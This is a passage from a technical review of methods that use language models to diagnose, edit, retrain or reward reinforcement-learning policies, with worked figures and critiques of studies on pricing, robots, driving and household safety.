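The policy takes whichever push has the higher score, so only the difference between the two scores matters. Let $\theta$ be the pole's angle and $\omega$ its angular speed. If the ten numbers are read in the order that makes the policy balance the pole, the original policy pushes right when

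$$7\theta + 6.5\,\omega > 0.2,$$

and the revised one pushes right when

$$7\theta + 6.3\,\omega > 0.5.$$

The cart's position and speed have the same weights for both actions, so they cancel out and the policy can't respond when the cart drifts from the middle. A stronger preference for pushing left would therefore probably make the cart run off its track sooner.

The program also accepted edits that may not have helped. In one case, the critic changed a single number and the average rose from 490.15 to 493.70. The improvement could easily be luck. The revised policy still fell 126 steps short of a perfect total over its 20 runs, so at least one run failed. Anyone using this rule on a policy with real consequences would need more runs to tell whether an edit helped.

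### Editing a hotel's prices

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, gave a language model a much larger table to edit and less information about it. The table sets room prices in a simulated hotel based on the time, the number of rooms available and the market state. Its 9,000 cells all start at $120. The benchmark is a fixed pricing rule that Zhu and Chang regard as a reference, not necessarily the best possible policy. Neither the starting table nor the benchmark came from reinforcement learning.

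An ordinary program compares the table's prices with the benchmark's in 12 regions, each covering a range of times, numbers of rooms and market conditions. For each region, it reports how often each policy charges each price, the average gap, and whether prices should go up or down. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads this report and proposes up to 16 changes, each shifting or resetting the prices in a rectangular block of the table. The model's input never includes the hotel's revenue or the benchmark's price for a particular situation.

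The process ran 125 times from the original table, with 20 rounds per run, which gave 2,500 candidates. A program chose the candidate whose mix of prices was closest to the benchmark's. Zhu and Chang then tested that candidate on 5,000 episodes that had not been used to make or choose the edits.

They measured the mismatch between two mixes of prices by adding up the differences in how often each price occurs:

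$$D(p,q) = \sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|.$$

This is 0 for identical mixes and 2 for mixes that share no prices. The table gives the mismatch with the benchmark for all episodes combined and for the average single episode.

| Policy | Revenue per available room | Mismatch, all episodes combined | Mismatch, average episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting table | $102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Benchmark | $108.75 | 0 | 0 |
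| Language model | $108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 |
| Simple projection | $107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 |
| Tree search | $98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 |
| Language model with shuffled reports | $94.30 | 0.294 | 0.919 |

The language model closed 95% of the revenue gap between the starting table and the benchmark, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But the *simple projection*, a program that converts the report into a table without a language model, closed 86% of the gap. The language model's advantage was small, although the model also matched the benchmark's prices within each episode more closely than the projection did.

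The shuffled reports test whether the language model was using the diagnosis. They have the usual format, but their contents are assigned to the wrong regions, so the language model might read that prices are too low in a region where they are too high. With these reports, revenue fell to $94.30, well below the starting table's revenue.

This control had 10 restarts instead of 125. The smaller number probably doesn't explain the result, because with correct reports the language model reached $105.50 after five restarts. A similar control would be useful for any critic that diagnoses a policy. If repairs based on a record of some other failure work just as well, the critic's diagnosis isn't helping.

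The result shows that the language model used the information about each region, but not that it could have found the faults itself. The comparison program had already located them and recommended a direction for each change. A critic that reads trajectories has to do both itself, and language models are much less reliable at that.

The tree search tried combinations of the same edits without a language model. It matched the benchmark's overall mix of prices better than the language model did, but earned less than the starting table. A hotel that charges $100 on half its nights and $150 on the other half has the same mix of prices whether it charges more on busy nights or quiet ones, but it will earn much less if it charges more on the quiet nights.

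More searching didn't solve the problem. The search in the table tried 500 candidates. Another search tried 2,461 and reduced the overall mismatch to 0.074, but still earned only $99.70.

Zhu and Chang also compared prices in the situations that the benchmark encountered. The tree search's table had a mismatch of 0.328, while the language model's had 1.197, slightly worse than the starting table's 1.153. The language model had reached almost the same revenue by pricing differently, which would matter to a hotel that wanted its approved pricing rule followed. The main result comes from a single run of the whole procedure, so it's unclear how much it would vary.

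### Changing a few weights in a large network

A language model can also edit part of a network that it couldn't write out in full. MIT researchers introduced the term *weight-space programming* for this kind of work in November 2026, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). In one of their experiments, a language model fixed a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from searching rather than understanding the network.

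*Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) applied the idea to a 3.6-billion-parameter vision-language-action model. The robot could turn on a stove, but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". GPT-6 Astra could inspect the weights and test its edits in a simulator. In its best session, it changed 65 of the 257,152 rows in the table that converts each token into numbers, moving words such as "cooker" closer to familiar ones such as "stove".

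On 765 held-out rewordings, the success rate rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. The edit turned 48 failures into successes and 4 successes into failures. Changing the same rows by the same amount in random directions gave 85.2%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the changes.

An advantage of this edit is that it is easy to tell which instructions it can affect. An instruction that contains none of the edited tokens gives the network the same input as before, so the policy's response to it can't change. The outcome stayed the same in all 430 test runs with such instructions. Changing a number in a linear policy, by contrast, can affect the action in any state.

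GPT-6 Astra discarded its final edit in 12 of 13 further sessions on other robot problems, and the one edit it kept brought no significant improvement. The robot policy had learned from demonstrations, and the tests measured task success, not safety.

### What a test of safety would need

R2PO and the hotel study measure reward and revenue, so neither shows that a language model can make a policy safer. A policy that always completes its task can still be unsafe. Gross reports that six networks written by language models for the simulated taxi all completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked them against the rule about keeping four units of fuel while carrying a passenger, two of the six broke it in every run.

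A safety test would start with a reinforcement-learning policy that has a known violation. The valley-car problem would be convenient because it is one of R2PO's ten tasks and Zhou and colleagues have already added a speed limit to it. The experiment would count violations separately from reward, before and after each edit.

The critic would also need different evidence. If a policy crashes in one run out of 20, the median run will look safe, and the summary will show that a failure occurred but not how. The critic therefore has to see the unsafe run, even at the risk of salience bias. It should also see how often such runs happen and what the policy did in similar states when nothing went wrong. If violations are rare, though, most batches of 20 runs won't contain one.

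The rule for keeping a revision would have to change too, because a policy can earn more reward by taking more risks. If $V(p)$ is the probability that policy $p$ ever reaches a violation, an engineer could keep the revision only when

$$V(p_1) < V(p_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \bar R(p_1) \ge \bar R(p_0) - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss of reward the engineer will accept. For a table with a complete model of its environment, such as the one for the frozen lake, Storm could calculate $V$. For a linear policy with continuous states, an engineer would need either a verifier like the one König and colleagues used or enough test runs to estimate a small probability.

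## Further training with actions and rewards supplied by a language model

When a network is too large for a language model to rewrite, an engineer can resume the network's training and let the language model guide it. The language model can choose some of the agent's actions, add to the agent's reward, or rewrite the reward function.

### How ULTRA works

ULTRA, the method in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a trained policy that earns less reward than it could.

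1. The policy plays several episodes, and a program turns the recorded numbers into sentences.
2. GPT-4o reads each episode and marks the critical states. Where it judges that the policy acted badly, it names a better action. It also gives a reason for each judgement.
3. A lookup table stores each critical state with the suggested action. GPT-4o also analyses what the policy did well and badly, as a guide for scoring actions later.
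4. Training resumes. When the agent reaches a state in the table, it takes the stored action, and GPT-4o scores that action from −1 to 1.

If $a_t$ is the policy's own choice in state $s_t$ and $a_t^{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's suggestion, the agent executes

$$a_t^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{LM}} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is critical},\\ a_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and receives the reward

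$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_t^{\text{env}} + \alpha\, r_t^{\text{LM}} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is critical},\\ r_t^{\text{env}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the environment's usual reward, $r_t^{\text{LM}}$ is GPT-4o's score for the executed action, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that score. ULTRA trains the network on these actions and rewards, which an override does not do. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less, and limits the size of each update.

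One published example comes from a version of Pong in which the agent moves its racket left and right. The racket was near the left edge, and the ball was far to the right and moving towards the opponent. The agent moved the racket two columns further from the ball, and GPT-4o scored this −0.8. The environment gives no reward until someone wins or loses, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 for Pong, so the combined reward is

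$$r_t = 0 + 0.5 \times (-0.8) = -0.4.$$

That is heavy, given that the penalty for losing is only 1. It is also questionable, because the researchers' prompt gives a ball moving towards the opponent as an example of an uncritical state, and GPT-4o itself wrote that the agent didn't need to catch the ball yet. At its recorded speed, the ball would have taken more than 20 steps to reach the opponent and come back, so the agent had plenty of time to undo a small move.

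### What ULTRA achieved

The researchers tested ULTRA on Pong and on three simulated walking robots, which earn reward for moving forward and staying upright. They compared it with two methods that use no language model. RICE trains a second network to find critical states and then restarts the agent from them, while LIR learns an extra reward. The table gives the average return over 100 episodes.

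| Method | Pong | Hopper (one leg) | Walker2d (two legs) | Ant (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.3 | 3,572 | 3,640 | 5,865 |
| RICE | 0.3 | 3,756 | 3,722 | 5,932 |
| LIR | 0.35 | 3,779 | 3,730 | 5,975 |
| Extra reward written by people | 0.3 | not tested | not tested | 5,912 |
| ULTRA, actions only | 0.4 | 3,842 | 3,804 | 6,024 |
| ULTRA, rewards only | 0.5 | 3,891 | 3,957 | 6,102 |
| ULTRA, both | 0.8 | 3,987 | 4,206 | 6,250 |

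If each Pong episode is a single win or loss, the agent's win rate rose from 65% to 90%. The robots' returns were 7–16% higher than with PPO. Rewards helped more than actions in every task, and combining the two worked best.

To test how well GPT-4o chose the critical states, the researchers had a trained network choose them instead. The return of the rewards-only version fell from 3,891 to 3,802 on Hopper and from 0.5 to 0.4 on Pong. When they kept GPT-4o's critical states but replaced its scores with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, the returns were 3,789 and 0.35. GPT-4o did better in both comparisons, but the differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of about 70 on Hopper). The researchers also did not test randomly chosen states or scrambled advice, like the shuffled reports in Zhu and Chang's hotel study.

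The introduction says the paper will assess how faithful the explanations are, but the results contain only a case study of three moments in Pong, which shows that GPT-4o's comments were plausible.

All these results measure return, not safety. A fall ends a Hopper episode, so a higher return might partly reflect fewer falls, but the paper doesn't count falls. Hopper also rewards speed, so a policy could increase its return by moving faster while falling more often.

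### States that never match the table

A lookup table works only if the agent returns to a state in the table. This happens constantly on the frozen lake, which has 16 squares, but Hopper's state consists of 11 continuous numbers, including the body's height and the speed of each joint. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 100 billion states.

With exact matching, the agent would almost never find its current state in the table, so ULTRA would amount to ordinary further training. The published algorithm doesn't include a rule for near matches, so it is unclear how the suggested actions improved Hopper's return. Accepting near matches would be risky, because a push that steadies the robot at one speed might topple it at another.

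Exact matching can fail even in a board game. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) examined agents learning Connect Four with extra rewards from a stored table of a language model's scores. For one type of agent, only 34% of lookups during training found an entry, and for another, 43%. When a lookup found nothing, the agent received no extra reward. Anyone using such a table should record how often it has an effect before crediting it with an improvement.

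### A wrong suggestion repeated at every visit

If the table contains a bad action, the agent takes it every time it reaches that state during training. ULTRA doesn't test suggestions in the simulator first, whereas Wu and colleagues did test their drone's candidate actions.

In principle, PPO can learn that a suggestion is bad. It judges an action by its *advantage*, which is the difference between the action's value and the return the agent normally gets from that state:

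$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

But if the agent always executes the suggestion in state $s$, $V(s)$ gradually approaches the value of the suggestion, and the advantage approaches zero. Suppose the suggestion causes a crash half the time and the policy's own choice would cause one 10% of the time. At first, the extra crashes make the average advantage negative. Once $V(s)$ reflects the higher crash rate, PPO receives little signal to make the suggestion less likely, and the agent never tries the better action.

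Merler, Bonetta and Magnini describe a similar problem in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*. They store a vision-language model's suggestions for a larger frozen lake and warn that always following them could lock the agent into poor behaviour. Their agent therefore asks for advice only when its policy is undecided between actions, and even then follows it only some of the time. The vision-language model, a small version of Gemma 3, never reached the goal when it controlled the agent alone. With its occasional advice, the agent learned to reach the goal in all five training runs, whereas some runs without advice never succeeded.

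This suggests that an agent can benefit from an unreliable adviser if it also tries its own actions. Merler and colleagues trained their agents from scratch and measured return. Their rule for when the agent asks for advice would need to change for repairing an unsafe policy, because such a policy may be quite certain about a dangerous action.

The update can also be wrong. In one part of the Connect Four study, a language model learned from a teacher's recorded moves. According to the project's description, moves from games with poor results had negative weights, which would make the model less likely to play them. But Luan and colleagues found from the training records that the weights were always positive, between 0.25 and 1.25. Training therefore also reinforced moves from lost games, though less strongly.

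### Extra reward that the policy can exploit

Adding to the reward can change which policy is best. One form of extra reward avoids this. It gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, and pays the agent $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ for each step. Over a run of $T$ steps, most of the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

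If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so the agent can't increase it by going in circles. Scoring individual actions doesn't guarantee this.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward function that gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, receiving 0.02 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice as much as a single reward of 1.

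ULTRA could encourage something similar. GPT-4o can add up to 0.5 to the reward for a good action in Pong, so three such actions would be worth more than winning. A policy might then prolong a rally to collect more of these rewards, though the published results don't show that this happened. Likewise, a repair that rewards an agent for escaping danger could teach it to seek danger in order to earn that reward.

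Some of the scores will also be wrong. In Connect Four, Luan and colleagues compared 9,954 stored scores with a reference based on the game's tactics, and about 80% had the right sign. Of 3,444 avoidable mistakes, 556 received a positive score, so the agent could be rewarded for making them.

A separate experiment used rules instead of a language model to generate the extra reward. Agents that received reward only at the end of the game won 57.2% of their test games. Those that also received the rule-based reward won 46.7%, and those that received it with the sign reversed won 2.8%. The extra reward had a strong effect on training, but it didn't help even with the intended sign.

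### Diagnosing a failed reward function

Wang and colleagues treat a badly written reward function as a bug to diagnose and fix. In their main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the function as a short Python program. An agent trains with it for 500 episodes, and a second program checks the results. If the agent succeeds often enough, it trains again from scratch with that reward for 3,000 episodes. Otherwise, the language model receives its code, the results and a diagnosis, and writes a new version. This happens up to three times.

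The researchers identified three types of failure:

- *Reward flooding* means that small, frequent rewards outweigh the reward for finishing the task, as with the 0.02 per step.
- A *misunderstanding of the environment* might consist of confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.
- *Weak shaping*, which was less common, means that the extra reward is too small to guide the agent.

If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns the language model about reward hacking. If the reward is below 0.1 and success is below 10%, it warns that the extra reward may be too weak.

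The table gives success rates for three of the nine grid worlds, each averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | No extra reward | First version by the language model | After diagnosis and revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8: find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor: search a corridor for a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
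| LavaGap: reach a goal without touching lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The diagnosed versions did very well on the first two tasks. But in LavaGap, the only one of the three with an obvious hazard, the agent did better with no extra reward.

Much of the improvement came from telling the language model about common failures, whether or not they had occurred. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common failures raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%. Diagnosing the particular failure gave a further gain, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

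Wang and colleagues also tested Haiku, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with a better prompt, which described the environment fully and included the list of failures from the start. With this prompt, the reward functions they used for training no longer misused the environment's actions or data fields. Revising the first reward function raised Opus 5's success on KeyCorridor from 84.2% to 99.9%, but none of the six comparisons across models and tasks was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With Haiku, generating several reward functions and keeping the best worked at least as well as diagnosis on both tasks, using the same number of training episodes.

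A wrong diagnosis can lead the language model to remove useful parts of the reward. This happened when Wang and colleagues tried the same checks on two simulated running and hopping robots, whose tasks have no defined point of success. The recorded success rate was therefore always zero while the reward was high, so the program warned of reward hacking every time. For a safety repair, the program would also need a count of violations.

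This loop repairs the reward function and then trains a new policy from scratch, so it does nothing to preserve an existing policy's good behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest continuing training from a trained policy as future work.

### Avoiding collisions while keeping formation

*Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (Yao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to safety. It describes training three wheeled robots to cross an area with moving obstacles while staying in formation. Avoiding an obstacle often means breaking formation, so the reward has to balance the two goals.

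Qwen2.5-72B wrote the reward function. After each round of training, it received the rate of success without collisions, the number of times a robot came too close to an obstacle, the formation error, the time taken and the average acceleration. The researchers left out the size of the reward because a language model could increase it by multiplying the whole function by a larger number.

| Round | Main change to the reward | Success without collision | Formation error |
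|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easier course) | Reach the destination and avoid obstacles | 60% | 74.6 |
| 1 | All tasks included | 50% | 56.0 |
| 2 | More weight on obstacles, and a penalty for approaching them | 95% | 73.8 |
| 3 | More weight on formation, with the other parts adjusted | 100% | 27.2 |

The second round nearly eliminated failures but made the formation worse, and the third corrected the formation. A language model revising a reward for safety could easily undo earlier work in the same way. Yao and colleagues report that the model may lose track of the original requirements after several rounds.

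The 100% success rate comes from only 20 episodes. A policy that fails 10% of the time would succeed in all 20 about once in eight attempts. In a larger test of 300 episodes for each of three random seeds, the success rate was 95%, compared with 93% for a reward designed by people and 79% for a conventional collision-avoidance method. The published results don't include the number of near misses, although Qwen received that number.

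The robots also avoided all the moving obstacles in a real-world demonstration in a 5-by-5-metre area. The study shows that a language model can use collision results to improve a reward during training, but it doesn't test whether the same process can repair a finished policy.

### Collision rates with reward code written by a language model

Results from simulated city driving are less encouraging. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the best published reward functions from Revolve and a variant called Revolve-auto by training new policies with them among cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. In Revolve, a language model writes many versions of the reward code and human feedback guides the selection.

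Huang and colleagues also propose a rival method in which a vision-language model helps set the reward during training. Whenever a detector detects a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, the model analyzes images and describes the danger, and this description affects the reward. The trained policy drives without the vision-language model.

| Source of the reward | Training episodes with a collision | Average distance per training episode | Collisions per test route | Test routes completed |
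|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolve | 76.7% | 910 m | 0.60 | 40% |
| Revolve-auto | 93.0% | 1,284 m | 0.60 | 40% |
| ChatScene (written by people) | 81.7% | 672 m | 0.60 | 40% |
| Chen (written by people) | 29.3% | 561 m | 0.50 | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 19.0% | 1,347 m | 0.20 | 57% |

The Revolve policies were unsafe, but one of the rewards written by people did just as badly, so having a language model write the code can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues also reused finished reward functions without letting a language model revise them for the new traffic. The experiment therefore shows that such functions may not transfer to new surroundings, but it doesn't show that diagnosis and revision would have failed.

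The comparison also depends on how collisions are counted. An episode ends at the first collision, and a car that drives further has more chances to crash. Revolve-auto had the lowest collision frequency in the study, at 0.81 per kilometre, compared with 1.61 for Huang and colleagues' method. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, since a collision in 19% of episodes averaging 1.35 km would be about 0.14 per kilometre. The paper probably averages the rates of individual episodes, which gives a crash after a few metres far more weight than a later one.

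Some of the lowest collision rates came from cars that hardly moved. One policy trained with a reward based on image matching crashed in only 2.4% of training episodes, but its average speed was 1.5 km/h.

### Scoring every driving decision

In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score actions directly, as ULTRA does, but at every step instead of only in critical states. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, gave scores from 0 to 10 to driving decisions on a simulated highway. The researchers tried three ways of combining the score with the simulator's reward, which favours speed and penalises collisions. The table shows results on the highway after 50,000 training steps. A speed score of 0 means 20 metres per second or less, and 1 means at least 30.

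| Reward | Runs without a collision | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 89% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 score added | 91% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 score averaged | 57% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 score centred | 80% | 0.70 |
| Gemma3 score added | 95% | 0.23 |
| Gemma3 score averaged | 99% | 0.26 |
| Gemma3 score centred | 97% | 0.22 |

Anvar and colleagues attribute some of these differences to the way they combined the rewards, but the three ways are almost identical. Let $R$ be the simulator's reward and $s$ the language model's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them gives $R+s$, and averaging gives half of that. Centring first subtracts 0.5 from the score and then rescales the total from the range −0.5 to 1.5 back to 0 to 1, which gives

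$$\frac{(R+s-0.5)+0.5}{2} = \frac{R+s}{2}.$$

This is exactly the average. Doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so all three versions should lead to the same behaviour. The range from 57% to 91% for Qwen3 therefore probably reflects variation between training runs. A single run is not enough to show that a language model's reward made a policy safer or more dangerous.

The difference between the two models is more consistent. All three policies trained with Gemma3's scores were slow and rarely crashed, even though the prompt specified a speed of about 30 metres per second when safe. The prompt included the car's speed and the time until it would hit the vehicle ahead, but nothing about neighbouring lanes, so neither model could determine whether a lane change was safe.

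Slow driving also has an unrealistic advantage in this simulator. The other cars pull ahead and leave the slow car on a nearly empty road, where there is little to hit. In real traffic, faster cars would keep coming up from behind.

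## Training the policy on pairs of safe and unsafe choices

In preference training, an engineer collects pairs of recorded choices, marks one choice in each pair as better, and trains the policy to favour it over the other. This requires only a comparison, whereas every method that adds a language model's scores to the reward depends on those scores being sensibly scaled. For a safety repair, the obvious pair is an unsafe action and a safe action that the policy could have taken in the same state.

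### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a widely used form of preference training for language models. Developers had previously trained a separate reward model on people's preferences and then used reinforcement learning to maximise its output. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips both steps and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. For a state $s$ with a better action $a^+$ and a worse action $a^-$, the loss is

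$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right).$$

- $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy in training takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy from before this training.
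- $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference. A smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

The formula comes from the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which people prefer $a^+$ to $a^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(s,a^+)-r(s,a^-))$ for some hidden reward $r$. Rafailov and colleagues consider the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to the reference. For that policy, the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the state. Subtracting one action's reward from the other's removes this term, which would be very hard to compute. The term cancels only if both actions are taken in the same state.

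Suppose a robot is holding a wet paper towel next to a running electric fan. It can turn the fan off, wipe it while it runs, or do something else. The table gives the loss for three possible policies, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | Probability of turning the fan off | Probability of wiping the running fan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.597 |
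| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.537 |

Policy A is what an engineer would want. Policy B has the lowest loss, although it turns the fan off only half as often as the reference does. The loss depends on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall while both shrink. Policy B puts the other 89% of the probability on actions outside the pair, some of which may be dangerous.

Training on preference pairs can make the preferred response less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained language models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The main cause was pairs whose two responses had similar representations inside the model. Removing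 those pairs prevented the fall more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both responses also drop on test examples. Anyone repairing a policy this way should therefore track the safe action's absolute probability.

### How SafeBranch builds its pairs

SafeBranch applies this loss to a simulated household robot. The policy is Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model that takes images of the room as input and picks the next step from 18 skills, such as opening, wiping and switching off. Its developers had not used reinforcement learning to train it for these tasks.

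The tasks come from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 161 household scenarios. GPT-4o drafted a machine-readable form of each safety rule, and a program checks each rule at a specified point in the task. For example, a robot must wipe a stained plate before putting an apple on it. If it wipes the plate afterwards, the final scene looks clean, so a check at the end would miss the mistake.

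*SafeBranch* illustrates the process with a robot that has to clean a dusty fan with a wet paper towel:

1. The policy attempts the task. It turns on the tap, soaks the towel and proposes wiping the fan, which is still running.
2. A program detects that the proposed action would break a rule, because the fan has to be off.
3. GPT-4o acts as critic. It receives the image, the history and the broken rule, identifies the step at fault if necessary, and writes short advice to turn the fan off first.
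4. The simulator goes back to that step, and the policy chooses again with the advice in its prompt. This time it turns the fan off.
5. A program deletes the advice, so the safe and unsafe actions now follow exactly the same input.
6. GPT-4o, now acting as judge, keeps the pair only if the safe action makes sense without the advice, is possible in that state, keeps the task on course and resolves the violation.
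7. After collecting the pairs, the researchers train the policy to imitate the safe actions, and then apply the DPO loss to the pairs.

Later in the same run, the robot announces that it has finished while the tap is still on. A rule about the final state detects this, and the critic recommends one more step. Violations at the end of a run were the more common kind, making up 585 of the 853 that the program detected in 608 runs.

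Because the policy produces the safe action itself, training on the pair can't require a skill that the policy lacks. Deleting the advice from the training prompts raised the share of test tasks that the policy completed safely without a critic from 13.8% to 28.1%. In one case, a policy trained with the advice left in explained its action by citing guidance that was no longer in its prompt.

### How good the pairs are

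Removing duplicates left 743 pairs. The judge accepted 675, and the researchers read those and kept 633, including 475 from the 78 training tasks. Human reviewers checked 100 pairs from different stages of the process and agreed with the judge on 93%, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.84. This is good evidence that the judge applied its criteria as a person would.

The critic's work is harder to assess. It is given the rule that was broken, so it doesn't have to detect the danger, and its task is easier than most diagnosis tests for language models. Even so, the researchers acknowledge that it can name the wrong step or suggest a repair that doesn't work. In 390 of the 743 pairs, an earlier action or state made the action unsafe. After the rollback, only 255 of the 390 new runs for those pairs avoided the same hazard.

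That leaves 135 runs that met the hazard again, but the judge and the researchers removed only 110 pairs. So at least 25 of the 633 remaining pairs must come from runs in which the repair didn't prevent the hazard. The safe actions in some of those pairs may still have been right, because a later action could have recreated the danger. AeroRSI imitates only actions that have passed a test flight, whereas SafeBranch relies mostly on a judge that reads each pair to decide whether to keep it.

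### Results on household tasks

The researchers set aside 32 tasks for evaluation. They also tested the policy on 147 scenes with an extra object and on 138 tasks with an unfamiliar target object. A *safe completion* means the robot reaches the goal and satisfies every rule that applies along the way.

| Method | Completed (32 tasks) | Completed safely (32 tasks) | Completed safely (extra object) | Completed safely (new target) |
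|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.6% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Imitating safe actions | 59.4% | 21.9% | 34.7% | 43.4% |
| Pairs of whole trajectories | 65.6% | 0% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| SafeBranch | 59.4% | 28.1% | 35.5% | 46.9% |
| No training, GPT-4o critic at every step | 65.6% | 40.6% | 52.4% | 61.6% |

After training, the policy safely completed 9 of the 32 tasks (0.281), up from 1 (0.031) before. It completed 19 tasks in total, safely or not (0.594), down from 21 (0.656). Ten of those 19 completions were still unsafe, nearly always because the robot left a hazard at the end.

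Training on pairs of whole trajectories brought no improvement on these tasks, even when both runs in every pair had reached the goal. Two whole runs differ in many ways unrelated to safety, so the training signal is spread over all of those differences. One policy trained this way put a peach on a dirty plate and immediately declared the task finished.

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. It raised the number of safe completions from 1 to 7, and training on pairs added two more. With an extra object in the scene, the difference between imitation and the full method was less than one percentage point. Training on pairs had a clearer effect on compliance with individual rules. With an extra object, the policy satisfied 58.9% of the applicable rules after the full training and 39.0% after imitation alone. With a new target, the figures were 79.5% and 68.9%.

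The result on the 32 tasks is probably too high, because the researchers used the same tasks to choose which version of the policy to report. The best version came after 30 training steps. Safe completion fell to 16.1% after 50 steps and to 3.4% after 150, when the policy completed only 31% of tasks at all. Likelihood displacement could cause this kind of decline, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained by imitation alone also got worse with longer training. The researchers trained only once with each method, and a single task changes the score by about three percentage points.

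The altered tasks are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose the version. Safe completion rose by 30 points with an extra object and by 42 points with a new target, while the completion rate fell by 8 and 11 points, respectively. Surprisingly, the policy did better on these tasks than on the original 32. Many may have been familiar to it, because the researchers made the altered tasks from existing household tasks and didn't report results separately for variants of training tasks.

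A GPT-4o critic that checked every step was safer than the trained policy on all three sets of tasks, but it has to keep calling GPT-4o during every run. It would make 1,875 calls in about 235 runs, as many as it took to build and filter the SafeBranch pairs. A correct diagnosis also didn't always lead the robot to act safely. In 34 of the 46 unsafe runs the researchers examined on tasks with an extra object, the critic had identified the missing clean-up step but the robot left it out again.

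### Repeating the method on a second simulator's data

*SafeBranch* also reports results on SafetyALFRED, a set of recorded household tasks from a different simulator. The policy chose the reference safe action in 43.8% of hazardous moments, up from 27.4%.

For what they call transfer, the researchers built new pairs from the second simulator's recordings and trained on those, rather than moving the trained policy to that simulator. They had nothing to roll back, so they gave the policy the category of the hazard as a hint, kept its answer if it matched the recorded safe action, and then deleted the hint. GPT-4o filtered the resulting pairs, leaving 367. The researchers didn't use a critic to locate a faulty step, and they tested the policy by comparing its actions with the recordings, without running the actions.

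Accuracy rose most for property damage, from 3.4% to 42.8%. It stayed at 7.9% for food spoilage, for which the method produced no training pairs. So a policy can learn from its own corrected answers on a second dataset, but there is little sign that this one learned to recognize kinds of hazards that were missing from its training examples.

### Making an agent safer without teaching it to refuse

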